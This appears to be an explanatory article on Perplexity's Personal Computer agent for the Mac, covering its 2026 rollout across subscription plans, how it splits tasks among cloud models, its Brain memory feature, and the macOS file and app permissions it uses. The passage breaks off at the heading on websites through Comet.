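# Perplexity's Personal Computer on the Mac and its May 2026 release to Pro, Max and Enterprise subscribers

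## What Perplexity released in May 2026, and what came before it

Personal Computer is an AI agent from the American company Perplexity AI. It works on the user's Mac, where it reads and writes files, operates applications and controls a web browser to finish a task the user has described in ordinary language. It extends an earlier Perplexity service, Computer, which runs on the company's servers. Perplexity released Personal Computer in April 2026 to subscribers of Max, its most expensive individual plan. On 7 May it released a new Mac app and opened the agent to Pro and Enterprise subscribers as well.

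Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive, founded Perplexity with three others in August 2022. Perplexity's best-known product is a search engine that uses language models to answer questions in prose, with links to its sources. The company also makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant. It relies largely on other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the most capable language models.

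Computer is Perplexity's cloud service, and Personal Computer extends it to the user's machine. Perplexity sells only software under these names.

### Language models, agents and where they run

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. On its own it cannot do anything else, such as open a file or send a message. Developers usually get around this with tool use. They write an ordinary program around the model and give the model a description of the actions that program can perform, such as reading a file or searching the web. When the model's output contains a request for one of those actions in an agreed format, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model uses to produce its next output.

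An agent is a program that repeats this loop towards a goal. Suppose a user asks one to turn a folder of receipts into a spreadsheet. The model might first output a request to list the folder. The program returns the file names, the model outputs a request for the first file, and the loop continues until the spreadsheet is finished or something stops it. Early mistakes can spread because each result becomes part of the input for the next step. The damage an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. A model that is harmless in a chat window could erase a photo library if the program around it accepts a delete command.

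"Local" can describe where an agent acts or where its model runs. A pure cloud agent acts and runs its model on a company's servers, so a file on the user's computer has to be uploaded before the agent can use it. A local agent acts directly on the user's machine, but its model often runs on a remote server because the strongest models need far more memory and processing power than a home computer has.

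The May release of Personal Computer acted on the Mac but did most of its reasoning in the cloud. It therefore did not need a high-performance Mac, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* (2026). MacTech quotes Perplexity's Beejoli Shah as saying that Personal Computer gives the existing cloud agent access to the local environment. That description is more exact than "local AI agent", the label much of the press used. Perplexity has since moved some of the model's work onto the Mac, first in a mixed mode in September and then in a fully local mode, which Hall (2026) reported on 20 October in *Perplexity’s Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline*.

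### OpenClaw

The press compared Personal Computer, and Computer before it, to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread very quickly in early 2026. Open-source means that anyone may read, copy and alter the code. The fullest description is in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026), a *Fortune* article based on an interview with Srinivas. OpenClaw typically runs on the user's own machine, with broad access to files, passwords and settings. It can work around the clock and keep a memory between sessions, and ForkLog cited these two features when it compared Personal Computer to OpenClaw in March.

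Setting it up takes some skill. Srinivas told Goldman that his own engineers had needed a long time, and he listed terminals (windows for typed commands), permissions, and API keys (codes that let one program use another company's service) as the obstacles.

Many people ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, because an agent that watches an inbox overnight needs a machine that stays awake, and a closed laptop normally goes to sleep. A spare machine also keeps the agent away from whatever is on the owner's main computer, but if the owner signs in to the same mail and storage accounts on both, the agent can still reach much of the same material. By May the practice was common enough that Thurrott's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is Now Available for All Mac Users* linked it to a shortage of Mac minis and Mac Studios, though without giving sales figures.

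The broad permissions were the main worry. An agent that can read and change everything can overwrite a document by mistake or send private information to the wrong place while nobody is watching. Srinivas compared OpenClaw's approach to malware because of how easily it could damage data or expose secrets. He had an interest in saying so, since he had launched a competing cloud product that same day. But Cult of Mac had no competing product, and its article *New Perplexity AI app opens Personal Computer to all Mac users* also attributed several security risks to OpenClaw's elevated permissions. It added that independent audits of the claim that products like Personal Computer are safer "remain limited". The top-rated comment under the MacRumors report on the May release came from a reader who doubted they would ever trust an AI with their whole file system.

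### From Computer to Personal Computer

Perplexity went from a cloud agent to a Mac agent in about seven weeks. At several points, the subscription plans that included one agent did not include the other.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Plans with Computer (cloud) | Plans with Personal Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Computer launches | Max | Did not yet exist |
| 11 March | Perplexity announces Personal Computer | Max; Enterprise version announced | None; waitlist opens |
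| By 13 March | Computer reaches more plans | Pro, Max, Enterprise | None; waitlist open |
| 16 April | Personal Computer launches on the Mac | Pro, Max, Enterprise | Max, plus the waitlist |
| 7 May | New Mac app | Pro, Max, Enterprise | Pro, Max, Enterprise |

Perplexity's first response to OpenClaw was Computer, an agent that ran in a locked-down environment on remote servers instead of on the user's machine. Srinivas described this design to Goldman as safer and more dependable. Users could assign Computer a task as they would a colleague on Slack, and it would work in the background. At launch, it drew on 19 models and was available only to Max subscribers, with Pro and Enterprise to follow within weeks.

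Two weeks later, on 11 March, Perplexity held its first developer conference, Ask 2026, in San Francisco. There it announced Personal Computer, a product that did act on the user's machine. According to The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026), it would run continuously on a Mac mini that the user supplied and connect that machine's files, applications and open sessions to Computer in the cloud. Perplexity opened a waitlist and restricted access to Max subscribers. In February, Srinivas had criticised a similar set-up, in which an always-on agent has wide access to a personal machine. Perplexity's answer was to keep the heavier work on its own servers and add safeguards, including approval for sensitive actions, a log of each session and a kill switch.

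Some later accounts get this stage wrong. KOCPC's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer Officially Arrives on Windows* (2026) reports that Perplexity launched a physical Mac mini product in March. But The Next Web wrote the day after the conference that the company was not manufacturing a device.

Meanwhile, the cloud service became available on the cheaper plans. Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), a third-party feed that copies software makers' announcements, has an entry dated 13 March in which Perplexity announced that Computer was open to all Pro subscribers and both Enterprise tiers. The entry summarizes a period of releases, so the change happened on or before that date. By mid-March, a Pro subscriber could give Computer a research job or a spreadsheet from a browser or an iPhone, but could not have it sort the contents of a folder on their Mac.

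Max subscribers got that ability in April. Perplexity sent out early-access invitations at the start of the month, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity released Personal Computer to all Max subscribers* (2026), and began the general release on 16 April. In its announcement, which AppleInsider reproduces, Perplexity promised access to all Max subscribers "and everyone on the waitlist". The software came as part of Perplexity's ordinary Mac app. A Mac mini was now optional, though the agent could run without interruption on a dedicated one.

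Pro subscribers' access during the following three weeks is less clear than the table suggests. eWeek's *Perplexity Launches ‘Personal Computer’ AI Assistant for Mac Users* reported that the Pro plan included Computer but not Personal Computer. Perplexity wrote in its notes of 17 April, as copied by Releasebot, that full access "is rolling out to all Pro subscribers". Some Pro users may therefore have had the agent before May, through either the gradual rollout or the waitlist. There is no count of them, and Perplexity first described Pro access as complete on 7 May.

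### The terms of 7 May

Perplexity did two separate things on Thursday 7 May. It published a new Mac app, and it extended Personal Computer beyond Max.

Anyone with a suitable Mac could download the app for free and use it to ask Perplexity questions, return to earlier conversations and dictate. Personal Computer was part of the same app but required a paid plan. The cheapest individual plan that included it had been Max, at $200 a month, and was now Pro, at $20 a month. Pro subscribers had been able to use the agent in the cloud since March, and it could now also open files and operate applications on their Macs.

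Reports differ over whether Enterprise customers were included. Hall, in *Perplexity AI app introduces ‘all-new native Mac experience’ for Personal Computer*, mentions only Pro and Max, while MacRumors says Pro and Enterprise subscribers newly gained access and MacTech lists all three. The shorter lists probably reflect the names of the individual plans. Cult of Mac gives both versions in one article.

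The phrase "all Mac users" was more misleading. It appears in the titles of the Thurrott and Cult of Mac reports, in Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users* and in HotHardware's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer AI Agent Is Now Available to All Mac Users*. A reader who saw only the title would conclude that the agent had become free. Most of the articles corrected this further down. HotHardware says that the agent features require a Pro or Max subscription, and Thurrott calls the feature "free to access" one sentence before saying that it needs a paid plan. Engadget made the biggest mistake, writing that everyone could use Personal Computer for "everyday queries, attachments and dictation", which are functions of the free app.

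Perplexity added to the confusion. In its release notes of 11 May, as copied by Releasebot, the company wrote that Personal Computer "is now available on Mac for everyone", without mentioning a subscription plan. It added that the agent works on any Mac, "desktop, laptop, or Mac Mini", so "everyone" may have partly meant owners of every kind of Mac, after two months of publicity built around the Mac mini. The announcement was wrong if "everyone" included people without a paid plan.

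The reported dates vary because of time zones and later publication. PoweredByAI's *Perplexity's Personal Computer is now available to everyone on Mac* (2026) is timestamped 2:32 a.m. on 8 May in Indian time, which was about 2 p.m. on 7 May in San Francisco. Its text dates the announcement to Thursday, which was 7 May. The 11 May notes were published after the release and do not mark another one.

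The app required macOS 14 Sonoma or later, the same minimum eWeek had given for the April release. Users had to download it directly from Perplexity's website because it was not yet in Apple's App Store. Installing apps this way is routine on a Mac, but Apple's store reviewers have not examined them, and users have to make sure that the download really comes from Perplexity.

Existing users also had to switch apps eventually. Perplexity's older Mac app still worked on 7 May, but the company said it would retire that app "in the coming weeks". Someone who had installed Perplexity's Mac software before that day could therefore have the right subscription but still be running the older app.

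### The Windows version

Personal Computer came to Windows in the summer, although Releasebot lists Perplexity's announcement that it "is now available in the Perplexity app for Windows" under 26 April 2026. If that date were right, Windows subscribers would have had the agent before most Pro subscribers on the Mac.

The entry's date of 26 April cannot be right. Releasebot's software first recorded the entry on 5 August, 101 days later, but it recorded every other entry in the feed within ten days of publication. The entry also includes changes made after April. One is Brain, a memory feature that Perplexity introduced in its notes of 13 July. Another is the renaming of shared workspaces from Spaces to Projects, though Perplexity was still using the old name when it announced new functions for them on 4 May. Perplexity's notes of 17 April, nine days before the supposed release, described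 the Windows version as "coming soon" and invited people to join a waitlist.

News reports show the actual order of events. In early June Perplexity announced Windows support, starting with Max and Enterprise Max subscribers, according to Riethmüller's *Perplexity brings AI agent "Personal Computer" to Windows* on the German technology site heise. A listing followed on 4 June on Product Hunt, a site where people present new software. The copy in hunted.space's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Windows* calls this a launch but says that access was going first to subscribers on those two plans who had joined the waitlist, so a few Windows users may have had the agent in June. The general release came on 28 July, when Perplexity posted its own announcement and SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity brings its Personal Computer AI agent to Windows* (2026) reported it as that day's news. The misdated entry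 in the feed most likely dates from the following week.

On Windows, Perplexity again began with its most expensive plans. SiliconANGLE reports that the July release went first to Max and Enterprise Max subscribers. KOCPC, writing three days later, also lists Pro. SiliconANGLE's account is better supported, because Perplexity's launch text, which TechSpot reproduces, ends with a note restricting the product to Max and Enterprise Max. On those terms, Pro subscribers who had gained the agent on their Macs in May did not get it on Windows in July.

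In September Perplexity added a similarly named product, Portable Computer, to its Windows app. Geekzone's *Perplexity portable computer is now available on Windows* (2026) describes it as a local version of Computer for PCs with suitable NVIDIA graphics hardware. It runs its models on the PC and sends nothing to the cloud without the user's permission. The Windows edition of Personal Computer, released in July, instead used Perplexity's servers for heavier work.

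## How one request is divided among cloud models

Computer can split the cloud part of a task among several models. One model, the orchestrator, plans the task, starts sub-agents to do the parts, and combines their results.

An IBM article attributes the interest in this design to two limits of using a single model, which IBM engineer Aaron Baughman explains. A single model works through a long job one step at a time, which is slow. Enough invoices and web pages will also fill its context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once. Sub-agents can work at the same time, and each has its own context window.

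### From request to result

The user describes the result they want, and the orchestrator writes a plan that breaks the job into parts. Since May, Computer has shown the user this plan and waited for approval before starting tasks that are long or use many credits. The sub-agents then work asynchronously, according to Techzine, so one waits for another only if it needs the other's output. They can search the web, draft documents, process data and send requests to connected services.

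Perplexity's release notes only outline how Computer divides a request among models. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a research system with a similar structure in more detail. Its orchestrator defines each sub-agent by an instruction, the relevant background information, the tools the sub-agent may use and the model that will run it. It creates sub-agents during the task, so a new one can build on what earlier ones returned. The orchestrator has only two tools, one to delegate and one to finish, and cannot act on the outside world directly. It is unclear whether Computer separates orchestration from execution as strictly, since at launch the same model handled both orchestration and coding.

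A sub-agent usually sends back much less than it has read. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, a sub-agent reads material that may be irrelevant and returns only the essential findings. This leaves room in the orchestrator's context window for the rest of the job, but the orchestrator cannot detect when the sub-agent has left out a detail.

### An example with invoices

Suppose a user asks Personal Computer to "compare the invoices in this folder with each vendor's current public price". Perplexity suggests a similar task for the Windows version, with an expenses spreadsheet instead of the folder. The tree below illustrates how an orchestrator could plan the job for three vendors.

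```
Compare the invoices with current public prices
|
+-- A. Read the invoices in the folder
|      Receives: the folder's location, the fields to extract
|      Returns:  vendor, product, quantity, unit price,
|                currency, billing period
|
+-- B. Find each vendor's current price       [needs A]
|      B1. Vendor 1  \
|      B2. Vendor 2   >  at the same time
|      B3. Vendor 3  /
|      Each receives: vendor, product, quantity,
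|                     currency, billing period
|      Each returns:  price, terms, web address, date,
|                     or "not found"
|
+-- C. Match prices, calculate differences    [needs A and B]
|      Receives: the rows from A and B
|      Returns:  a table of differences, a list of
|                doubtful matches
|
+-- D. Orchestrator checks the table and
       writes the answer                      [needs C]
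```

Only step A needs the Mac, because the folder is there. The price lookups need the vendors' names from step A but don't depend on one another. If reading the invoices took two minutes, each lookup three minutes and the last two steps a minute each, the job would take 13 minutes in sequence and 7 with the lookups in parallel. With ten vendors, it would take 34 minutes in sequence and still 7 in parallel if Computer could run all ten lookups at once.

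The orchestrator also has to choose which details to leave out of a sub-agent's instructions. A sub-agent looking up the public price needs the number of seats and the billing period, in this case 12 seats billed monthly, because the price may depend on them, but it does not need the invoice amount. Leaving that amount out keeps a private figure out of the web searches and avoids steering the sub-agent towards whichever public price matches it.

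### When a part fails

If Vendor 2 has taken its prices off its website, the sub-agent can return "not found". The orchestrator can then look for a reseller's price or leave a gap in the table with a note. Techzine reports that Computer creates further sub-agents by itself when it runs into a problem.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists the usual ways to keep a long job going after a failed step. The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, can save checkpoints so that work resumes from the last good point, retry a failed action, or set a timeout so that one stuck step does not hold up everything else. Retrying helps if a vendor's website was briefly down, but it cannot find a price that the vendor does not publish. It can also do harm, for example by sending an email twice when the first attempt had gone through. Since April, users have also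 been able to stop a running sub-agent or type a new instruction without restarting the task.

Perplexity has published one figure that indicates roughly how often parts fail. It concerns Search as Code, a method in which the agent runs and filters its searches through a short program. In the notes of 24 August, as copied by Releasebot, Perplexity wrote that two batches of updates had raised "execution reliability" from 81.9% to 92.6%, but it did not define the term. If it means the share of these programs that run without error, and if failures are independent, the chance that ten lookups all work on the first try is about 46% (0.926¹⁰). A job with many parts therefore needs a way to recover from failures even when each part is fairly reliable.

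A sub-agent that finishes with the wrong answer is harder to deal with. Vendor 3's website might show the monthly price for customers who pay a year in advance, while the invoice is for month-to-month billing. If the sub-agent returns the price without that condition, the final table will wrongly show an overcharge.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), a paper about coding agents, separates coordination from verification. Orchestrators of the kind it describes confirm that an agent followed the agreed procedure and reported that it was finished, but not that its output is correct. When Perplexity described its orchestrator's job in July, it mentioned planning the work, routing the parts and combining the results, but not checking them. A capable orchestrator may still catch a mismatch if it is visible in the results, which is why the lookups in the example return the terms and web address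 along with the price.

Perplexity released a separate tool, Check Sources, in July. It compares the claims in a finished answer with their cited sources, so it could flag a price that does not appear on the vendor's page, but it is less likely to help if the sub-agent in step A misread the invoice.

### The models at launch

VentureBeat and Goldman name the same six of Computer's 19 launch models and give each a job.

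| Model | Maker | Job at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Orchestration and coding |
| Gemini | Google | Deep research |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Recall from long texts and broad web search |
| Grok | xAI | Light tasks where speed matters |
| Nano Banana | Google | Images |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | Video |

Neither account describes what the other 13 models did, but VentureBeat reports that Perplexity used Chinese open-source models, which it ran in its own American data centers after further training. Computer automatically sent each part of a task to a suitable model, a process known as model routing. Users could also assign parts to particular models themselves. Perplexity planned to change the line-up as new models appeared, and by mid-March it was advertising more than 20 models.

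The table mixes two kinds of division. Some tasks need a particular type of model, as making a video needs a video model, however good the system's language models are. Others, such as research and writing, could be done by Claude, Gemini, GPT or Grok, and Perplexity has to judge correctly which would do each one best.

### From default orchestrators to effort levels

The orchestrator has the most influence on a task because it writes the plan and the instructions that every other model follows. Perplexity changed the default orchestrator twice in Computer's first ten weeks and later gave users more control over the choice.

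| Date of notes or launch, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Claude Opus 4.6 is the default orchestrator |
| 17 April | Claude Opus 4.7 becomes the default; users can choose GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead |
| 4 May | GPT-5.5 starts to replace Opus 4.7 as the default for Pro and Max |
| 13 July | Claude Fable 5 becomes available as an orchestrator; users can switch orchestrators within a task |
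| 24 August | GPT-5.6 Terra becomes the default for sub-agents and an option for orchestration; GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the main model for scheduled tasks |
| 21 September | Effort levels replace the choice of model for users who do not want to make it |
| 5 October | GPT-6.1 Sol runs the lowest effort level |

Zieminski (2026) points out in *Perplexity Computer in May 2026* that a subscriber who had used Computer since launch thus had three default orchestrators in 68 days. Two came from Anthropic and the third from OpenAI. A reader commented under the article that someone can adjust a prompt until it works well with Opus 4.7, but then Perplexity changes the default and the same prompt "quietly stops working". The reader reported no test, but models do respond differently to the same wording, and a user who had not read the release notes might blame the prompt. Users can avoid the problem by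 selecting a model by hand. Zieminski, who writes a newsletter on AI products, preferred to keep Opus for hard reasoning.

The article also lists GPT-5.5 as limited to Max, which conflicts with Perplexity's notes of 4 May. The notes are probably more reliable, because the article still listed Personal Computer as limited to Max twelve days after its release to Pro.

The model switching Perplexity added in July works between turns. A user can start with a fast model and choose a stronger one for a difficult follow-up, or go back to a cheaper one once the hard part is over. The conversation carries over in both cases.

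In September Perplexity offered a simpler choice of four effort levels: Light, Standard, High and Ultra. Perplexity selects the model and the amount of reasoning for each. It suggests Light for putting vendor invoices into a spreadsheet, and Ultra for judging whether to enter a market under different growth assumptions. A fifth setting, Custom, lets the user choose both the model and the reasoning level. With the effort levels, most people don't have to learn model names, but Perplexity can change the model behind a level without changing its label, so anyone who depends on consistent behaviour still needs Custom.

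Perplexity still offers the same four levels and Custom in December 2026, going by the latest notes in Releasebot's feed, which date from 6 November. Enterprise administrators can also set a default level for each role in the organisation, according to those notes. GPT-6 Astra is available for both orchestration and sub-agents, but only on eligible Pro and Max accounts. In its notes, Perplexity names the model behind Light but not those behind the other three levels.

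Mac users have had less convenient access to the effort levels. Zieminski (2026), in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, found in November that the mobile apps had the effort slider but the desktop apps did not. Perplexity had introduced the slider on the web first and promised to add it to the apps later.

Perplexity's Agent API, a service for developers, also has similar levels. Its "ultra" level runs three agents on the same task and merges their findings. Perplexity has not described Computer's Ultra that way, so the shared name is only weak evidence that the two work alike.

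### Perplexity's case for using many models

Srinivas told Goldman that "the orchestration is the product" and that a model is a tool. He compared Computer to a team whose members have different strengths. Perplexity can pick from all the leading models. If each is best at something different, a company that relies on one maker's models has to accept their weak spots.

According to Perplexity executives cited by VentureBeat, two models handled more than 90% of enterprise tasks on Perplexity in January 2025, but by December no model handled more than 25%. The executives also called Claude Opus 4.6 "a terrible writer" while praising its coding. Data Phoenix reports that in December 2025 users preferred Gemini Flash for visual work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding, and did most of their medical research with GPT-5.1.

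These figures show that usage spread across more models, but not that results improved. The executives acknowledged that Perplexity's own routing caused part of the shift, so the figures partly reflect the company's decisions. About 21 new leading models also appeared in 2025, one every 17.5 days on average, and usage would probably have spread among them even if they had all been good at the same things.

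A better test is to compare a mixture of models with a single model on the same tasks. The model marketplace OpenRouter did this with Fusion, a tool that gives a question to several models and has one of them combine the answers. OpenRouter's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 together scored 69.0% on 100 research tasks from Perplexity's own DRACO benchmark, against 65.3% for Fable 5 alone. Three cheaper models together came within a percentage point of Fable 5 at about half the cost.

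One result from the same test weakens the case for specialisation. When OpenRouter ran Opus 4.8 twice and combined the two answers, the score rose by nearly seven points. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* concludes that the combining step probably accounts for most of the gain. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Opus 4.8 started from a lower score than Fable 5 and had more room to improve. A fairer test would compare the mixed pair with two combined answers from Fable 5. Still, a company with only one good model could get some of this benefit by running it more than once and combining the answers.

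LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports a larger gain on programming and command-line tasks, where a mixture solved 14 of 21 and one model alone solved 9. With so few tasks, the difference could be much smaller in a larger test. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, since LiteLLM sells software for using many models and OpenRouter sells access to them. In both tests, several models worked on the same problem, whereas Computer usually gives each part of a request to one model. Perplexity's Model Council option is closer to Fusion. Two to eight models answer a question independently, and Computer reports where they agree and disagree.

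*Maestro* (2026) is closer to Computer's method. Its orchestrator is a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained to call on one of five specialists at each step. The specialists, which include one model for charts and another for medicine, have at most 9 billion parameters each. The paper reports that the combination can match or beat much larger commercial models, which is good evidence that routing works when the models are specialised. The result is less encouraging for Perplexity's business, because every model in the system is open-source and other companies could build something similar.

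Perplexity's defaults only partly support the argument that model makers are specialising. The main defaults it announced between May and October all came from OpenAI: GPT-5.5 as orchestrator, GPT Image 2 for images, GPT-5.6 Terra for sub-agents, GPT-5.6 Luna for scheduled tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol for Light effort. If makers were specialising, these jobs would probably go to several of them. The defaults suggest that one maker's models can cover most of the work, but they do not settle the question, since Computer can still route particular parts of a request elsewhere and users can pick other models.

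They also make Perplexity more dependent on a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their own agents, and VentureBeat raises the possibility that model makers could restrict access or give companies like Perplexity worse service. Model makers could also raise their prices. Srinivas told Goldman that he was not worried, since Anthropic and Google had congratulated him on the launch and Perplexity would adapt if anything changed. The congratulations don't guarantee much, but the claim that Perplexity could adapt is better supported, because in May the company replaced an Anthropic model with an OpenAI one in the most important position. It also offers open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which it could keep running if their makers stopped cooperating. The frequent changes of default annoy users, but they also suggest that no single supplier is indispensable, although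 losing OpenAI and Anthropic together would be much more serious.

Asplund (2026) notes in *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* that the AI laboratories typically caught up with Perplexity's new products within 6 to 12 months. Asplund thinks the data that Computer accumulates as people use it for work might give Perplexity a more lasting advantage. A rival can copy the orchestration method more easily than a customer's history of past tasks.

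### Brain, and memory between tasks

Computer uses some of that history through Brain, its memory system. Brain keeps a private record of the user's earlier sessions, files, connected services and decisions as linked pages on people, projects and preferences, and updates it overnight. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity releases Brain Memory System for Perplexity Computer* explains that the system groups information by topic and retrieves it only when a task needs it, which limits the amount of text in each request.

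For the invoices, Brain might supply a memory that Vendor 2 gives this customer a 10% discount. The orchestrator could then account for the discount without asking the user. If the discount had since expired, the memory would cause an error in the new comparison. Each memory links to the session it came from, and users can delete it.

Perplexity reported in July that Brain had raised the correctness of answers by 25% and recall by 16%, and had cut costs by 13%, on tasks with earlier context to draw on. Brain would therefore help little with a user's first task of a new kind. The company said only that the figures came from "testing". It did not give the number of tasks or the scoring method, or say whether 25% was a relative increase. If 60% of answers were correct before, a relative rise of 25% would bring that to 75%, while a rise of 25 percentage points would bring it to 85%. Tech Jacks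 Solutions identified all three figures as internal results and found no independent evaluation.

Two weeks later Perplexity reported a further improvement, in which Computer loads a catalogue of Brain's pages at the start of every session to help the model find the right one. Perplexity credited the change with a gain of 10 percentage points on unnamed memory benchmarks and a fall of about 6% in "internal dissatisfaction" on tasks that rely heavily on memory. It did not explain how it measured dissatisfaction.

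Brain began as a research preview for Max and Enterprise Max. Perplexity extended it to Max subscribers worldwide in July, and in November turned it on in every Project, its shared workspace, at no extra charge. A Project's Brain updates daily from the conversations and files there, so one person's findings can be used in a colleague's next task.

### Summarising long conversations

Each new turn in a task normally includes the conversation so far, so a long conversation costs more to continue and eventually outgrows the context window. Computer deals with this by replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary. In March it began letting users with long conversations choose between keeping the full text for more detail and continuing from a summary at lower cost.

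Since November, Computer has written these summaries in the background for new long-running conversations. Perplexity reports that this reduced the pauses by 94% and the credits used per turn by 7%. The credit saving is small, so the main benefit is less waiting. Perplexity has not disclosed how it measured either figure or how many conversations it compared, and the 94% could refer to the number of pauses or to the time they took.

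A summary can omit a detail that matters later, such as a note that Vendor 3's price excluded tax. Many agent systems reduce this risk by keeping progress logs and other working notes in files, a practice that *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes. In the invoice example, the orchestrator could save the full table of prices and terms as soon as the lookups finished and reread it before writing the answer.

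## How it reaches files, Mac applications, websites and online services

For the invoice job, Personal Computer has to open the folder on the Mac and load the vendors' web pages. If the user wants the result emailed to a colleague, it also needs access to a mail account. Personal Computer can read and write files directly, control Mac applications, operate the Comet browser, and send requests to online services through connectors. These methods need different permissions and tend to fail in different ways.

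### Files and folders

The user chooses which folders the agent may use. Castellano writes in *What is Personal Computer?*, a Perplexity help center page, that users can connect any folder on the Mac and that Computer can then read, write and search its files. It can also rename files, according to AppleInsider's *Personal Computer from Perplexity can make a Mac an always-on AI operator*. iClarified (2026) gives the example of the agent sorting a cluttered Downloads folder into sensibly named project folders.

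macOS has its own controls on top of Perplexity's. A Mac user can decide which apps may open files in the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, as Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* explains. A much broader permission, Full Disk Access, covers every file on the machine. Apple includes in this the data of other apps such as Mail, Messages and Safari, as well as Time Machine backups.

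It is unclear whether Personal Computer needs Full Disk Access. A Times of AI setup guide tells users to grant it, but Castellano does not mention it, and sorting a Downloads folder does not require it. With Full Disk Access on, macOS would no longer stop the app from opening files outside the connected folders, leaving only Perplexity's own software to do so. A cautious user could connect one folder, leave Full Disk Access off, and reconsider if a task fails.

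A program can extract the text of most PDF invoices exactly. If an invoice is a scan or a photo, a model has to recognise the characters in the image, and it may read a 3 as an 8. Other failures are easier to notice, such as when a file needs a password, or when iCloud has moved it off the Mac to save space and the Mac is offline.

Editing a file is riskier than reading it. An agent can change part of a file or replace the whole file with a new version, and Perplexity has not disclosed when Personal Computer does each. A rewritten spreadsheet can look right but contain a fixed number where the original calculated the total with a formula, so the total will be wrong as soon as someone adds a row.

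### What the sandbox covers

MacRumors reports that Personal Computer creates files in a "secure sandbox". At least part of that sandbox is in the cloud, since MacTech's *Personal Computer now available to all users on macOS* (2026) reports that the product plans and runs heavier tasks in Perplexity's "secure cloud sandbox". A finished file therefore has to leave the sandbox to reach the Mac folder where the user wants it.

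For a new spreadsheet, the sandbox probably receives the figures from the invoices and runs a short program to build the file, which Personal Computer then copies into the connected folder. If a bug makes the program delete everything it can find, it deletes only what is in the sandbox.

The sandbox no longer helps once the copying starts. If the folder already contains a file called "Invoices 2026", the new one could replace it, and Perplexity has not disclosed how it handles such a clash. The sandbox also can't protect files that the agent moves or renames, because that work has to happen in the real folder. For these changes the user depends on approval and undo, which the next section covers.

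### The Command Bar and the active app

Pressing both Command keys at once in any application opens the Command Bar, a floating field where users can type or speak requests to the agent. Uncrate's *Perplexity Personal Computer* describes the shortcut as a double tap on Command, but Thurrott's *Perplexity Releases Personal Computer for Mac* quotes Perplexity's instruction to press both keys.

The Command Bar takes the current application into account. Perplexity, quoted by eWeek, says Computer "sees your active app and surfaces the right tools automatically". This could mean only that it identifies the application in front, which any Mac program can do and which would be enough to offer note-taking actions in Notes. It could also mean that it reads the text in the window, which requires more permission. Perplexity has not disclosed how much the Command Bar reads when it opens, before the user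 asks for anything.

Once the user makes a request, the agent reads content. In Perplexity's main example, someone opens the Command Bar in Notes and asks Computer to do the tasks on their to-do list. Computer reads the list, works out how to accomplish each item, and uses local files, iMessage, email and the web to carry them out.

### How one program operates another

Mac software has three main ways to operate another application: scripting commands, the accessibility interface, and screenshots combined with simulated clicks.

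Scripting commands are instructions that an application's developer has made available to other programs. They are usually written in AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications. Mail, for example, has a command for creating a message, so a script can supply the recipient, subject and text without using the menus. Mail then creates the message or returns an error. Many applications offer few commands or none, and a script can't use a function that has no command.

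Apple built the accessibility interface for screen readers and other aids for disabled people. Applications use it to provide a structured description of the elements in their windows, such as a button labelled "Send" or a text field and its current contents. Another program can find the button by its label and press it. This works in far more applications than scripting does, although developers sometimes leave buttons unlabelled.

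The agent program takes a screenshot, a model locates the right button, and the program simulates a mouse click there. This method can work with anything visible, but it is slow because the model needs a new image after almost every step. A click can also land on the wrong thing if a window moves after the screenshot.

macOS has separate permissions for these methods. AiMessage's *Permissions*, the documentation of another Mac app, shows how they can add up for a single application. AiMessage needs the Automation permission to send messages through AppleScript, and it needs Full Disk Access to read the database of past messages. Automation applies to one controlled application at a time.

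The Accessibility permission is much wider. It lets an app control the whole Mac, so a user can't grant it for Notes and withhold it for Mail. The user has to grant it specifically after an alert, according to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*. Screen recording also needs consent, as Apple's *Allow apps to use screen and audio recording* explains.

| Method | What the agent receives | macOS permission | Known use in Personal Computer |
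|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting commands | Data or an error from the application | Automation, for each controlled application | Possible through an optional add-on; built-in use undisclosed |
| Accessibility interface | Labels and contents of buttons, fields and other elements | Accessibility | Setup requests the permission; exact use undisclosed |
| Screenshots and simulated clicks | An image of the screen | Screen recording for the image, Accessibility for the clicks | Undisclosed for Mac applications |

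The best evidence of how Personal Computer controls the Mac comes from heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable*, which reports that the agent requests the Accessibility permission during setup and then works through it. This narrows down the method but doesn't settle it, because a program needs that permission both to press a labelled button and to simulate a click.

Castellano lists Mail, Finder, Slack, Messages and Notes among the applications the agent can operate, while MacRumors says it works across any Mac app. If the broader claim is true, Personal Computer can't rely on scripting alone. Perplexity has not disclosed which method the agent tries first, or how well it handles applications the company has not named. Users can learn a little from the Mac's Privacy & Security settings, which list the apps that have requested each permission.

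The simplest failure is a missing permission. After changing screen recording and some other permissions, the user may have to quit and reopen the app, according to the University of Michigan's *Grant App Permissions on macOS Privacy Settings*. Unexpected windows are another common problem for software of this kind. For example, a system update dialog can cover the button the agent was going to press. The worst errors produce no error message. If the user clicks on a different conversation while the agent is writing in Messages, the text could go to the wrong person.

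### Websites through Comet

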